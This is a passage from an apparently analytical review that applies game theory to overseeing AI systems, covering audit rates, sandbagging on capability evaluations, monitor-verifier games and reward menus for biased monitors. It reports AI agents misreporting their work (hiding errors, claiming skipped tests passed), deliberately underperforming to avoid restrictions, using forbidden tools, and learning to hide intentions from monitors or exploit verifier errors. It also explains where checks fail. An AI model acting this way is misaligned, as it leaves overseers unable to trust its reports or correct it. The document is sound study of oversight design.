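No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the AI complies, the overseer prefers not to audit, and the AI then prefers to cheat. If the AI cheats, the overseer prefers to audit, and the AI then prefers to comply. In equilibrium, both randomise. If the overseer audits with probability y, the AI is indifferent between cheating and complying when 4(1 − y) = 16y, so y is 20 per cent. If the AI cheats with probability x, the overseer is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when 20x = 1, so x is 5 per cent.

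*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the general formulas. The rate of violations is the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for a detection, and the rate of inspections is the gain from a violation divided by the penalty. The penalty here is 20, because a cheat who is caught loses the gain of 4 plus another 16.

Each player's behaviour thus depends only on the other's payoffs, so heavier penalties don't reduce cheating. If the overseer doubles the penalty to 40, the AI still cheats 5 per cent of the time, but the overseer audits half as often, so the share of tasks with undetected cheating rises from 4 to 4.5 per cent. Cheaper audits do reduce cheating. If an audit costs 0.2 instead of 1, the AI cheats only 1 per cent of the time.

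The AI cheats in this game's only equilibrium, so uniqueness alone is not enough for the overseer. The overseer can solve this by committing to audit 21 per cent of tasks. Cheating then has an expected payoff of 0.79 × 4 − 0.21 × 16 = −0.2, and compliance is the AI's only best response. With the commitment, the overseer loses 0.21 per task to audits. Without it, the overseer loses an average of 1 per task to audits and undetected cheating. At exactly 20 per cent, the AI would be indifferent and might still cheat. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) also consider such cases, choosing audit policies by the worst equilibrium each one allows. They leave noisy and partial checks to future work.

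Once the commitment to audit makes the AI always comply, each audit lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 and finds no violations, so the overseer is tempted to skip it. An automatic random draw that the overseer cannot override would make the commitment easier to keep.

In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification, a borrower knows how much its project earned, and a lender, who must pay to find out, commits in advance to when it will check. If checks cannot be random, the best contract resembles ordinary debt, with a fixed repayment and an inspection only when the borrower says it cannot pay. By the same logic, an overseer should check only reports of "safe".

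In 2014, Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman studied how to allocate a single good when everyone wants it and the allocator can check claims at a cost but cannot charge anyone. For example, a dean may have one vacant post to give to a department. The best rule names a favoured department, which gets the post unless another department's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds a threshold. In that case, the dean checks the claim that is highest after subtracting this cost, and gives that department the post if the claim is true. The only penalty for a lie is losing the post, so the dean cannot make up for fewer checks with larger fines. An overseer who can punish an AI system only by withholding a permission is in a similar position.

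### Evidence an AI can withhold but not forge

Some lies need no penalty because the liar can't make them convincing. A student who speaks no French can't pass a French exam, although a fluent speaker can fail one on purpose. Economists call proof that can't be faked, such as the passing grade, hard evidence.

In 1986, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied settings in which each type can claim to be only certain types. Bergemann and colleagues apply this idea to AI systems. Their verification order ranks type t above type t′ when t can pass every evaluation that t′ can pass. An AI can then claim to be any type below its own in the order, but none above it.

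The order must be transitive, meaning that if A can pose as B and B can pose as C, then A can pose as C. Without this, honest reporting may achieve less than a mechanism that relies on lies. Suppose A can pose as B and B can pose as C, but A cannot pose as C. Every type prefers outcome y to outcome x, and the designer wants A to get x and the others to get y. If B reports honestly, the claim "B" must earn y, so A will also claim to be B and get y. But if only the claim "C" earns y, B will claim to be C, and A cannot make the same claim. Transitivity holds if evidence consists of certificates, because if A has all of B's certificates and B has all of C's, then A has all of C's.

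Ben-Porath and Lipman asked in 2012 which rules a designer can implement when players can support their claims with partial proofs. The example of two AIs paid for agreeing shows how proofs can remove a bad equilibrium. When the code is buggy, both can report "safe" and earn 2 each from the merged code. Suppose the checker can find an input on which the code fails, and the overseer pays 3 for such an input. The checker then earns more by presenting the input than by lying, so joint lying about buggy code is no longer an equilibrium. Safe code has no failing input, so the payment does not affect honest reports of "safe".

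The two AIs can still agree to call safe code buggy, because no single input proves that code has no bugs. The overseer can prevent this by sending code back only when someone presents a failing input. But it will then merge buggy code whenever the checker suspects a bug and cannot demonstrate it.

### When an evaluation reveals what an AI can do

An AI sandbags when it deliberately does badly on an evaluation. In terms of the verification order, a strong AI that sandbags is withholding evidence of its strength. Bergemann and colleagues work out when an evaluation is useful even though the AI might sandbag.

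In their example, the right action is a number θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The AI observes θ and the overseer does not. The overseer loses (a − θ)² if the AI takes action a, while the AI would like to choose θ + b, where b is its bias. The AI cannot take an action above its capability c. After an evaluation, the overseer can cap the AI's action, for example with a spending limit. When the AI has the capability to exceed a cap ā larger than b, raising the cap slightly changes the overseer's payoff at the rate

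(1 − ā)² − b².

The best cap for such an AI is therefore 1 − b. A more biased AI should get a tighter cap.

A strong AI can deliberately score as low as a weak one, and it always prefers a looser cap. So if the overseer gives weaker AIs looser caps, it cannot expect strong AIs to score honestly. Whether this matters depends on how bias varies with capability, as two illustrative cases with equally likely types show.

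| | Weak AI, c = 0.8 | Strong AI, c = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger AI is less biased | Bias 0.4, best cap 0.6 | Bias 0.1, best cap 0.9 |
| Stronger AI is more biased | Bias 0.1, best cap 0.8 | Bias 0.4, best cap 0.6 |

If the stronger AI is less biased, it gets the looser cap by showing its strength, which the weaker AI cannot imitate. The overseer then does as well as if it knew each AI's type, with an average loss of 0.042, compared with 0.047 under the best single cap for both.

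If the stronger AI is more biased, it would sandbag to get the cap of 0.8. The overseer's best policy is then a single cap of about 0.71 for both AIs, so the evaluation is useless. Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of capabilities. When bias first rises with capability and then falls, the best policy gives a range of intermediate AIs the same cap and allows the strongest more freedom.

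This is a problem for AI companies' policies, which generally require more safeguards as a model's measured capabilities rise. An AI that wanted fewer restrictions would have a reason to score low. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions or to the removal of knowledge.

The overseer also has to know how bias and capability are related before it can tell whether its evaluation is useful, and nobody knows this for advanced AI systems. Better tests could make the question less important. Researchers have tried adding a little noise to a model's parameters to reveal hidden abilities. If this works reliably, a strong AI would be less able to pass as weak.

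### What counts as a penalty for an AI system

Chen's fines apply to a company, which has a financial reason to avoid them. An AI could instead be penalised with lower reward in training, fewer permissions, or withdrawal from use.

Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards have no upper or lower limit and use up none of the overseer's resources, since raising a number in a training program need not use any. A reward of minus infinity stands for prohibiting an action. On these assumptions, an overseer can deter any lie that it has some chance of detecting. But to prohibit an action in practice, the overseer has to be able to recognise it and block it.

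If an AI gains g from lying and the largest possible penalty is P̄, the overseer must catch at least a fraction g/P̄ of lies to deter it. If g is 4 and P̄ is 10, that fraction is 40 per cent. Removing permissions is a limited penalty, because an AI can lose no more than the permissions are worth to it. Withdrawing an AI from use deters it only if its aims depend on staying in use.

A training method can limit the effect of a penalty, however large the overseer makes it. Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way of training language models, compares several answers to the same prompt. In its standard form, it scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, four are honest and earn 0, and four are lies that earn 4. If the overseer catches none of the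 lies, each lie scores +1 and each honest answer −1, so training makes lying more likely. If it catches one lie and imposes an enormous penalty, that lie scores about −2.65, and the other seven answers, including the three undetected lies, score about +0.38 each. Raising the penalty from a thousand to a million would hardly change these scores.

With a 1 per cent chance of catching each lie, only about 4 per cent of such groups contain a caught lie. Training then favours lying on average, however large the penalty, even though any penalty above 400 should be enough according to the formula g/q. In this example, the overseer would have to catch about a quarter of lies before even an unlimited penalty made training discourage lying on average.

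Penalties can also make lies harder to catch. Bergemann and colleagues point out that if developers retrain or remove the systems they catch misbehaving, the ones that escape detection survive. Over many rounds this favours systems that misbehave only when oversight is weak, even if none of them reasons about penalties. They cite work in which a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. In the formula, a larger P may therefore reduce q.

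### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, use an inspection game to train language models. By an incentive they mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely, not that the model thinks about rewards. A solver answers questions and an auditor decides whether to send an answer for a full check. The solver gets r_A unless a check finds its answer bad, in which case it gets r_M. A bad answer is also worth an extra Ω to it, for example because an earlier stage of training rewarded confident guesses. The auditor earns r_catch for a justified audit, pays r_fp for a false alarm, and pays r_audit for every audit. In the mixed equilibrium,

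chance of a good answer = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp),

chance of an audit = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

With r_catch = 20, r_audit = 1, r_fp = 0, Ω = 4 and r_A − r_M = 20, these are 95 and 20 per cent, as in the inspection game above.

Because the overseer also sets the auditor's rewards, it can in principle place this equilibrium anywhere. But Agarwal and colleagues argue that gradual training will not generally settle there. They therefore change the rewards during training to keep the models close to a state with good answers and few audits, which is not an equilibrium. This departs from the aim of implementation theory. If training continued with fixed rewards, nothing in the model would maintain the good behaviour.

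In the experiment, both players are copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model. The solver writes a program or abstains. The auditor then writes one test meant to expose a bug, or abstains. Standard tests for each problem determine whether the program is correct. The overseer values a correct program at 1, a caught error at 0.5, an abstention at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and an uncaught error at −1. In each of 80 rounds, a controller picks one of eight reward schemes, trains the solver and then the auditor under it, and measures the result. It picks schemes that have recently done well more often, but keeps trying the others.

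Agarwal and colleagues compare this with two fixed reward schemes and with training the solver alone, all with the same total number of training steps. They measure how often the solver submits a wrong program on 200 problems not used in training. The rate was 61.9 per cent before training.

| Training method | Wrong programs after training |
| --- | --- |
| Rewards chosen by the controller | 28.6% |
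| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The controller's rate is 52 per cent lower than the best of the others. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, the solver submitted wrong programs 56.75 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent with fixed rewards of 0 or 1. But it solved fewer problems, because it abstained much more often. Judged by the overseer's values, it did worse on these problems than the untrained model.

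Most of the improvement seems to come from knowing when to abstain. When the researchers forced the trained solver to answer every LiveCodeBench problem, it failed 85 per cent of them, about as many as the untrained model. It failed 99 per cent of the problems on which it would have abstained. Rewarding abstention was not enough to teach this skill, since a solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining did so 97.5 per cent of the time.

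It is less clear that the improvement came from changing the rewards during training. Two of the three comparison methods gave no reward for either abstaining or a wrong program, so the solver had no reason to prefer abstaining. The default scheme gave 0.1 for either an abstention or an uncaught error. Some of the controller's other schemes gave up to 0.55 for abstaining or penalised uncaught errors, and these might have worked just as well if left fixed. Agarwal and colleagues defend the default scheme as a strong comparison because the controller's final estimates rank it third of eight, very close to the top. However, those estimates are for models that had trained under all eight schemes in turn. Each method also had only one training run.

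Midway through training under the default rewards, the auditor abstained 99.7 per cent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the inspection game, in which audits stop being worthwhile once correct programs become common. But about 60 per cent of the solver's programs on the held-out problems were still wrong, so the auditor had many bugs to find. A simpler explanation is that the default scheme gave it a penalty of 2 for an invalid test and none for ignoring a bug.

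The design depends on a trustworthy way to settle disputes. The standard tests provide one for these coding problems, but Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such clean feedback is unusual. For other work they suggest a human judge or a debate between AIs, and they extend the theory to judges that make mistakes. A judge that condemns 80 per cent of bad answers and 10 per cent of good ones would raise the audit rate needed in the example from 20 to about 29 per cent. If persuasive bad answers fool the judge so often that it condemns them no more often than good ones, no penalty helps.

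Agarwal and colleagues also propose, but do not test, a way to use an expensive judge sparingly. The judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of the rest, and both AIs lose reward when the sample exposes an error that the auditor missed. An auditor therefore can't hide every error by never flagging anything. The scheme reduces how often the overseer needs the judge, but the judge must still be able to recognise a bad answer.

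## An agent, a monitor and a verifier

An AI agent that searches the web, runs tools and edits files can do something wrong along the way that its final answer doesn't show. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when human raters judge such work from a partial view. In its example, one assistant fails to install some software and hides the error message, and the rater prefers it to an assistant that leaves the message visible. A policy π is an agent's way of choosing actions. In the paper's notation, J(π) is the average true value of what the policy does, and J_obs(π) is its average value as the rater sees it. Standard training on the ratings maximises J_obs, so it can reward an agent for looking better than it is.

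In the November 2026 preprint *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues add a second AI that sees what the rater misses. They turn the arrangement into a game and prove that, under certain conditions, the agent doesn't deceive in any equilibrium.

### The game and its equilibrium

1. The agent does a task, which leaves a full record τ. An evaluator sees only a part of it, O(τ), and gives the reward R_obs(O(τ)).
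2. A monitor sees the full record and makes a claim k. It either points out a deception or reports that there is none.
3. A fixed verifier gives the claim a score V(τ, O(τ), k). The monitor's payoff is V, and the agent's is R_obs(O(τ)) − λV, where λ is the penalty weight.

A perfect verifier, V*, scores claims as follows, where c is the monitor's stake.

| | Correct claim | Incorrect claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
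| Record contains a deception | c | −c |
| Record contains no deception | 0 | −c |

A subgame-perfect oversight equilibrium is a pair of policies, π̂ for the agent and μ̂ for the monitor, that meets two conditions. First, after every possible record, including those the agent never produces, the monitor makes only claims with the highest score. Second, no other policy would give the agent a higher average payoff against this monitor. The equilibrium is faithful if the agent never deceives and the monitor's claims are always correct.

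Because the monitor sees the whole record, every record starts its own subgame. The definition therefore doesn't have to specify beliefs, unlike the one for the code-review game, where the checker couldn't see whether the code was safe.

At least one equilibrium exists if the numbers of states, actions and claims are finite. For each record, the monitor can choose a claim with the highest score. The agent then faces an ordinary decision problem, in which each record is worth R_obs minus λ times that score. A finite problem of this kind always has a best policy, which forms an equilibrium together with the monitor's choices.

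The proof also shows that the monitor's best claim depends only on the record and the verifier, so the agent and the monitor can't get stuck in a bad equilibrium by expecting the wrong thing of each other. The monitor looks for the claim that the verifier will score highest, and the guarantee is only as good as those scores. In the inspection game, some cheating survived because auditing reduced the overseer's payoff. Here nothing is deducted from the monitor's payoff for making a claim, and no player's payoff includes the cost of running two more models on every task.

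### With a perfect verifier

Let Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π) be the amount by which the evaluator overrates a policy. Suppose that some policy π* is best by the true standard J and never deceives. Li and colleagues prove that every equilibrium is faithful if, for every policy π that sometimes deceives,

λ E_π[max V*] > Δ(π) − Δ(π*),

where max V* is the highest score any claim can get on the record.

The monitor's part follows from the table, since a correct claim always scores higher than an incorrect one. The agent's gain from using π instead of π* is then

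[J(π) − J(π*)] + [Δ(π) − Δ(π*)] − λ E_π[max V*].

The first bracket is at most zero because π* is best by the true standard, and the condition makes the rest negative. An agent that deceived could therefore do better by switching to π*, so its policy can't be part of an equilibrium.

Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug properly, which is worth 0.6 and looks worth 0.6. It can also skip most of the tests and report that they all passed, which is worth 0.2 and looks worth 0.9. With c = 1, the condition for this policy is λ > 0.7. At λ = 1, the agent gets 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for deception, compared with 0.6 for honest work. Any λ above 0.3 would deter it, but the theorem's condition is stricter because it ignores the fall in true value from 0.6 to 0.2.

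Even a large λ may not satisfy the condition, because it has to hold for policies that deceive very rarely. Suppose the agent can also do a careless but honest job that is worth 0.5 and looks worth 0.7. If it does this almost always and skips tests on one task in a thousand, Δ(π) is about 0.2, so λ would have to exceed 200. If it skips tests on one task in a million, λ would have to exceed 200,000, and no finite λ is large enough for every frequency.

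At λ = 1, the agent in this example would still not deceive, but it would choose the careless job over the proper one. Each deceptive task earns it −0.1, each careless one 0.7 and each proper one 0.6. The penalty deters deception but does not correct the evaluator's other mistakes.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose the verifier's score can differ from the perfect score by up to ε on any record and any claim. Under the perfect score, a correct claim scores at least c more than an incorrect one. Errors can lower the correct claim's score by at most ε and raise the incorrect claim's by at most ε, so the difference is at least c − 2ε. If ε is less than c/2, the monitor still prefers correct claims.

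The agent needs a stronger incentive than before, because an honest record may now cost it up to λε. The condition becomes

λ Σ [P_π(τ) − P_π*(τ)] [max V(τ) − ε] > Δ(π) − Δ(π*),

where P_π(τ) is the probability that policy π produces record τ, and the sum covers the records that π produces more often than π* does. The rest of the proof is the same.

With c = 1 and ε = 0.4, exposing a deception scores at least 0.6 and missing it at most −0.6. On an honest record, a correct "no issue" scores at least −0.4 and a false accusation at most −0.6. In the coding example, the penalty may be as low as 0.6λ for the agent that skips tests and as high as 0.4λ for the honest one. The gap between these penalties can therefore be as small as 0.2λ. It must exceed 0.7 to guarantee the condition for this deceptive policy, so λ has to be above 3.5 instead of 0.7. At λ = 4, deception earns at most 0.9 − 2.4 =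 −1.5 and honesty at least 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.

If ε rises to 0.6, a correct "no issue" may score −0.6 and a false accusation −0.4, so the monitor would accuse an honest agent. It would still expose real deceptions, because the correct and incorrect scores are 2c apart in that case. The limit of c/2 therefore comes from false accusations.

### Training the agent and the monitor

Li and colleagues tested the idea in three environments. In a role-playing task, the agent plays a professional whose private work log records a mistake or misdeed, such as recommending products that earn it secret commissions. A client asks about the consequences, and the agent can confess or cover up. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions by searching the web, but also has a forbidden tool that looks up the correct answer. In WebShop, it shops among 1.18 million products and has two forbidden tools that make the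 task easier.

The agents were three small language models, Gemma-3-4B-IT, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The same models served as monitors, and the verifier was a fixed Qwen3-8B. The researchers updated the monitor several times for each update of the agent, so that the monitor could keep up with changes in the agent's behaviour.

They compared this method with training on the task reward alone, adding general safety training, using a fixed monitor that gives a yes-or-no verdict, and teaching the agent to monitor its own reasoning. They also tested a version of the method with a frozen monitor, which makes the same kind of claims to the same verifier but never learns. The table gives results for the full method, the frozen-monitor version and training on the task reward alone. "Compliant success" means a correct answer or a fully successful purchase without using a forbidden tool.

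| Agent and training method | Role-playing: deception (%) | SearchQA: compliant success (%) | WebShop: compliant success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT, task reward only | 93.4 ± 5.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 5.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT, frozen monitor | 60.4 ± 37.1 | 21.3 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 5.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT, trained monitor | 6.3 ± 17.1 | 38.2 ± 0.4 | 67.2 ± 12.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, task reward only | 76.7 ± 16.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.6 ± 6.8 |
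| Qwen3-4B, frozen monitor | 22.4 ± 29.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 14.1 ± 10.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained monitor | 9.4 ± 18.9 | 46.8 ± 0.4 | 79.7 ± 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, task reward only | 30.9 ± 19.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, frozen monitor | 96.6 ± 7.2 | 37.6 ± 0.4 | 80.5 ± 7.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained monitor | 7.2 ± 17.7 | 47.4 ± 0.4 | 85.9 ± 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, weaker trained monitor | 5.6 ± 13.5 | 47.8 ± 0.4 | 85.2 ± 7.2 |

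On average, the trained monitor beats the best alternative for each model by 26.0 percentage points in role-playing, 15.3 in SearchQA and 39.8 in WebShop. In WebShop, it leads by 50 and 64 points for the two smaller models but by only 5 for Qwen3-8B.

The paper doesn't explain its ± figures. The WebShop figures match the wider side of a 95 per cent confidence interval for 64 shopping episodes (128 with Qwen3-8B), so the 5-point lead could easily be due to chance. The role-playing figures probably show how much individual conversations differ. Neither shows how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

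Stopping the agents from using forbidden tools was easier than getting them to do the task without those tools. In SearchQA, the self-monitoring agents never used the forbidden lookup, but those based on Gemma-3-4B-IT also never answered a question correctly. Honesty reduced task performance in role-playing too, where all three models got lower scores from the task's reward model with the trained monitor than when trained on the task reward alone.

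Under the fixed yes-or-no monitor, deception in role-playing fell at first and then rose sharply. Li and colleagues explain that training reinforces deceptive answers that get past a fixed monitor. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran each setting ten times and found that a fixed monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success during training, and that heavier penalties suppressed cheating but also encouraged evasion.

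Detection is fairly easy in these experiments. In SearchQA and WebShop, every use of a forbidden tool appears in the record, where a simple filter could find it. Much of the rule-breaking is also open. The Gemma agent trained on the task reward alone used the forbidden lookup on 99.7 per cent of questions but concealed it on only 14.6 per cent. Role-playing is a better test of deception, but there the monitor can read what the agent did wrong in the work log.

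The weaker monitor was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an older and smaller model than the Qwen3-8B agent it watched. It caught less deception early in training and usually needed more updates, but the final results were about the same. The experiment suggests that a weaker model can learn to find evidence against a stronger one. It doesn't show that a weaker model can judge that evidence, because the verifier was still as large as the agent.

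### How accurate the verifier has to be

To make verification easier, the monitor has to quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence, and explain in one sentence why the behaviour is dishonest. A text search first checks that the quotations are real. The verifier then assesses whether they support the explanation, a task known as natural language inference, and gives a score between −1 and 1.

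Negative scores don't count towards the agent's penalty. In the theoretical game, a negative score would raise the agent's payoff, so an agent could gain from a failed accusation.

Li and colleagues say that any λ above 1 outweighs the gain from deception when task rewards lie between 0 and 1. This is true if the verifier always gives a proven deception the full score. If it gives 0.5, the next score down, λ may have to exceed 2. Missed deceptions raise the required λ further, as in the general rule that a penalty must be at least g/q.

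The researchers also changed the verifier's model and removed parts of its design one at a time. The results below use SearchQA's measures.

| Verifier | Correct accusations rejected | False accusations approved | Estimated ε/c | Compliant success | Forbidden tool use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full design, Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 0.18 | 46.8% | 0.0% |
| Full design, Qwen3-4B | 20.0% | 0.8% | 0.40 | 42.3% | 0.0% |
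| Full design, Gemma-3-4B-IT | 24.3% | 6.9% | 0.49 | 41.1% | 0.5% |
| Without the inference format | 9.0% | 4.3% | 0.18 | 41.1% | 0.1% |
| Without the text search | 2.5% | 50.6% | 1.01 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Without reasoning | 87.1% | 0.0% | 1.74 | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The four designs with an estimated error below the theorem's limit of 0.5 worked, and the two above it failed. The estimate is twice the larger of the two average error rates, because a wrong verdict can move a score from c to −c, so the limit corresponds to an error rate of 25 per cent. These results do not confirm the theorem, because its ε is the largest error on any record, which equals the estimate only if mistakes are equally likely on every record.

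Suppose a verifier recognises every kind of deception except one, which makes up 9 per cent of cases. Its estimated error would be 0.18, the same as for the best design in the table, but an agent that learned to use only that kind of deception would never be penalised. The table also has no design with an estimated error between 0.49 and 1.01, so it can't show where the method starts to fail.

Other research on imperfect verifiers supports this concern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews such studies and concludes that the harm from a verifier's errors depends less on how common they are than on whether the model in training can find and repeat them. The review considers the evidence strong only in a narrow set of settings, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added random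 errors to the rewards used to train a coding model. Its score stayed within about 1 percentage point of the score with clean rewards at error rates of up to 20 per cent, and within about 2 points at 30 per cent. They don't claim a general threshold. An average error rate of 25 per cent might therefore be harmless if the errors are random, but a much lower rate might be too high if the agent can exploit the errors.

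### Assumptions about the agent

Both theorems assume that some policy is best by the true standard and also free of deception, but there may be no such policy. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study an AI assistant and a human who each see only part of the situation. They prove that the best assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even when the human plays optimally. If the verifier counts such interference as deception, no best policy is faithful and the theorems don't apply. A heavy penalty could still stop the interference, but the human would get a worse result.

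The theorems also allow more than one equilibrium. Two honest ways of doing a task may earn the same reward, and a deceptive record may support several correct accusations. Neither player deceives in any of the equilibria.

A separate result is that training reaches such an equilibrium under idealised conditions. The monitor must learn faster and faster relative to the agent, and each must have a single resting point that its learning reaches from any start. The monitor must also be able to give zero probability to every claim that isn't among the best. A language model normally gives every possible output at least a tiny probability, so it can only approximate this. Li and colleagues call convergence in practice an open problem. The theorems also don't cover side deals between the agent and the monitor.

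The most basic limitation is that the verifier can judge only what is recorded. Suppose a worker knows that its code has a bug, writes nothing about it and reports the code as safe. A worker that had missed the bug would leave the same record. Even a perfect verifier has to treat the two alike, so it either punishes an honest mistake or lets a lie pass. Similarly, it can't distinguish an agent that behaves well only while waiting for a better opportunity from one that means to keep behaving well, or an agent that hides an ability by not using it from one that lacks the ability.

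Finding a hidden ability may require changing the model as well as reading its record. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Prompting the models to do their best did not reliably reveal their full ability, but further training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently did.

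## Using a second AI: reward menus, peer reports and debate

The monitor in the monitor-verifier game cares only about its score. Another monitor might have its own view of what the agent should do, and if it sets the agent's rewards, it can steer the agent towards that view. Bergemann and colleagues design a menu of rewards that prevents this, even though the overseer doesn't know either AI's exact preferences.

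### A biased monitor picks from a menu

As in the sandbagging example, a strong AI, here called the actor, sees the right action θ, a random number between 0 and 1, and chooses an action a. A weaker AI, the monitor, can't see θ but knows the actor's bias b, perhaps from reading its reasoning. The monitor has a bias w of its own. The payoffs, before any rewards, are

overseer: −(a − θ)²

actor: −(a − θ − b)²

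monitor: −(a − θ − w)².

If the monitor can set any rewards, it gives the actor −2(b − w)a, which makes θ + w the actor's best choice. The action then reflects the monitor's bias w instead of the actor's bias b, and the overseer loses w².

Giving the monitor less power is sometimes better. Suppose w is 0.1, and the actor's bias is 0.3 with probability p and otherwise zero. The overseer should let the monitor set rewards only if p is above about 12 per cent. If p is between about 9 and 12 per cent, the monitor should choose which actions to permit. If p is below about 9 per cent, the monitor should only decide whether to let the actor act or to impose a fixed action of 1/2.

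The overseer can do even better by fixing a menu of reward schedules in advance, with one schedule for each bias the actor might have. The monitor then in effect reports a bias b̂ by picking a schedule.

| Actor's action | Reward under the schedule for b̂ |
| --- | --- |
| Any a from 0 to 1 | −2b̂a |
| ā, well above 1 | (ā − 1)² − 2āb̂ |
| 1 − ā, well below 0 | (ā − 1)² − 2(1 − ā)b̂ |
| Anything else | −∞ |

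The first row cancels the bias, because

−(a − θ − b)² − 2b̂a = −(a − θ − (b − b̂))² + terms that do not depend on a.

The actor therefore behaves as if its bias were b − b̂. If the report is true, it chooses θ.

The two extreme actions deter false reports. The actor prefers ā to 1 exactly when θ + b − b̂ is above 1, and prefers 1 − ā to 0 exactly when θ + b − b̂ is below 0. Neither condition can hold after a true report. But if the monitor understates the bias, the actor chooses ā whenever θ is close enough to 1, and if the monitor overstates it, the actor chooses 1 − ā whenever θ is close enough to 0.

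Suppose b is 0.3, w is 0.1 and ā is 2, so the extreme actions are 2 and −1. The schedule for the true bias gives a reward of −0.6a for any action a between 0 and 1, −0.2 for action 2 and 1.6 for action −1. When θ is 0.5, the actor would choose 0.8 without rewards. With the rewards, its best action is 0.5, which gives it a payoff of −0.39, compared with −1.64 for either extreme.

The monitor does best when the actor chooses θ + 0.1. It can get this for most values of θ by reporting a bias of 0.2, but the actor then chooses 2 when θ is above 0.9. This lie gives the monitor an average loss of 0.09, compared with 0.01 if it tells the truth. Smaller lies also increase its loss. Understating the bias by 0.01 reduces the loss from ordinary actions by about 0.002 but increases the loss from the extreme action by about 0.008.

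Proposition 10 of the paper covers every case in which the overseer knows a bound w̄ on the size of the monitor's bias and sets

ā > 1 + w̄ + √(w̄² + 2w̄).

For every w within the bound and every possible b, the monitor's only optimal choice is then the schedule for the true bias, and the actor chooses a = θ with probability one. The actor's choice is also unique unless θ is exactly 0 or 1, which happens with probability zero. In those cases, the actor is indifferent between θ and an extreme action.

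Honesty is therefore the only subgame-perfect outcome, apart from the ties. Suspicious beliefs can't support a bad equilibrium, because the actor knows everything relevant when it moves and the monitor can predict what it will do. So this menu achieves full implementation, unlike the paper's general results.

### What the menu requires

The overseer needs a reliable bound on the monitor's bias. When ā is 2, the design works as long as the bias is below 0.25. A monitor with a bias of 0.3 would gain by slightly understating the actor's bias. A looser bound requires more extreme actions. If the bound w̄ is 1, ā has to exceed 3.73, although the right action is never above 1.

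The monitor also has to know the actor's bias exactly, since an honest mistake triggers the same extreme actions as a lie. Suppose the overseer sets ā at 1.56, about the lowest value that works when w̄ is 0.1, and the monitor's report is off by 0.05. The actor then takes an extreme action 5 per cent of the time, and the overseer loses about 0.020 on average. If the monitor could set rewards freely and made errors of the same size in either direction, the overseer would lose only 0.0125. Reading an AI's reasoning seems unlikely to reveal its bias that precisely.

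The cancellation also depends on the form of the payoffs. If the actor cared twice as much about its own aim, so that its payoff was −2(a − θ − b)², the schedule for the true bias would remove only half of that bias. An actor with a bias of 0.3 would choose θ + 0.15.

Finally, the extreme actions have to be possible, and the overseer has to be willing to allow them. If the action is the size of a budget, −1 has no meaning. If a very large action could do irreversible damage, few overseers would want to reward it, even though the actor never takes it in equilibrium.

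### Scoring one AI's report against another's

Bergemann and colleagues also study AIs that each know something about the others. Their design follows an idea from Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean's 1988 work on auctions. If an AI's type affects what it believes about the other AIs, its report of its own type implies a forecast of their reports, which the overseer can score.

Let β(t | t̂ᵢ) be the probability that an AI of type t̂ᵢ assigns to the others having types t. If AI i reports t̂ᵢ and the others report t̂₋ᵢ, its score is

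Λ[2β(t̂₋ᵢ | t̂ᵢ) − Σ β(t | t̂ᵢ)²],

where the sum covers all possible t and Λ sets the stakes. If the others are honest, a false report lowers the expected score by Λ times the squared distance between the true forecast and the false one. The overseer also makes a payment that cancels the AI's own interest in the outcome, and sets the reward to −∞ if the AIs' actions depart from the intended ones. If every two types of an AI have different beliefs about the others, a large enough Λ can implement any rule that the AIs are able to carry out.

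In the paper's example, the state is equally likely to be 1 or 0. In state 1, two AIs both see H. In state 0, one of them, chosen at random, sees L and the other sees H. The overseer wants both AIs to take the action that matches the state, but each AI prefers action 1. An AI that sees H believes there is a two-in-three chance that the other also saw H, while an AI that sees L is certain that the other saw H. These beliefs give the following scores when Λ is 1.

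| | Other reports H | Other reports L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| AI reports L | 1 | −1 |

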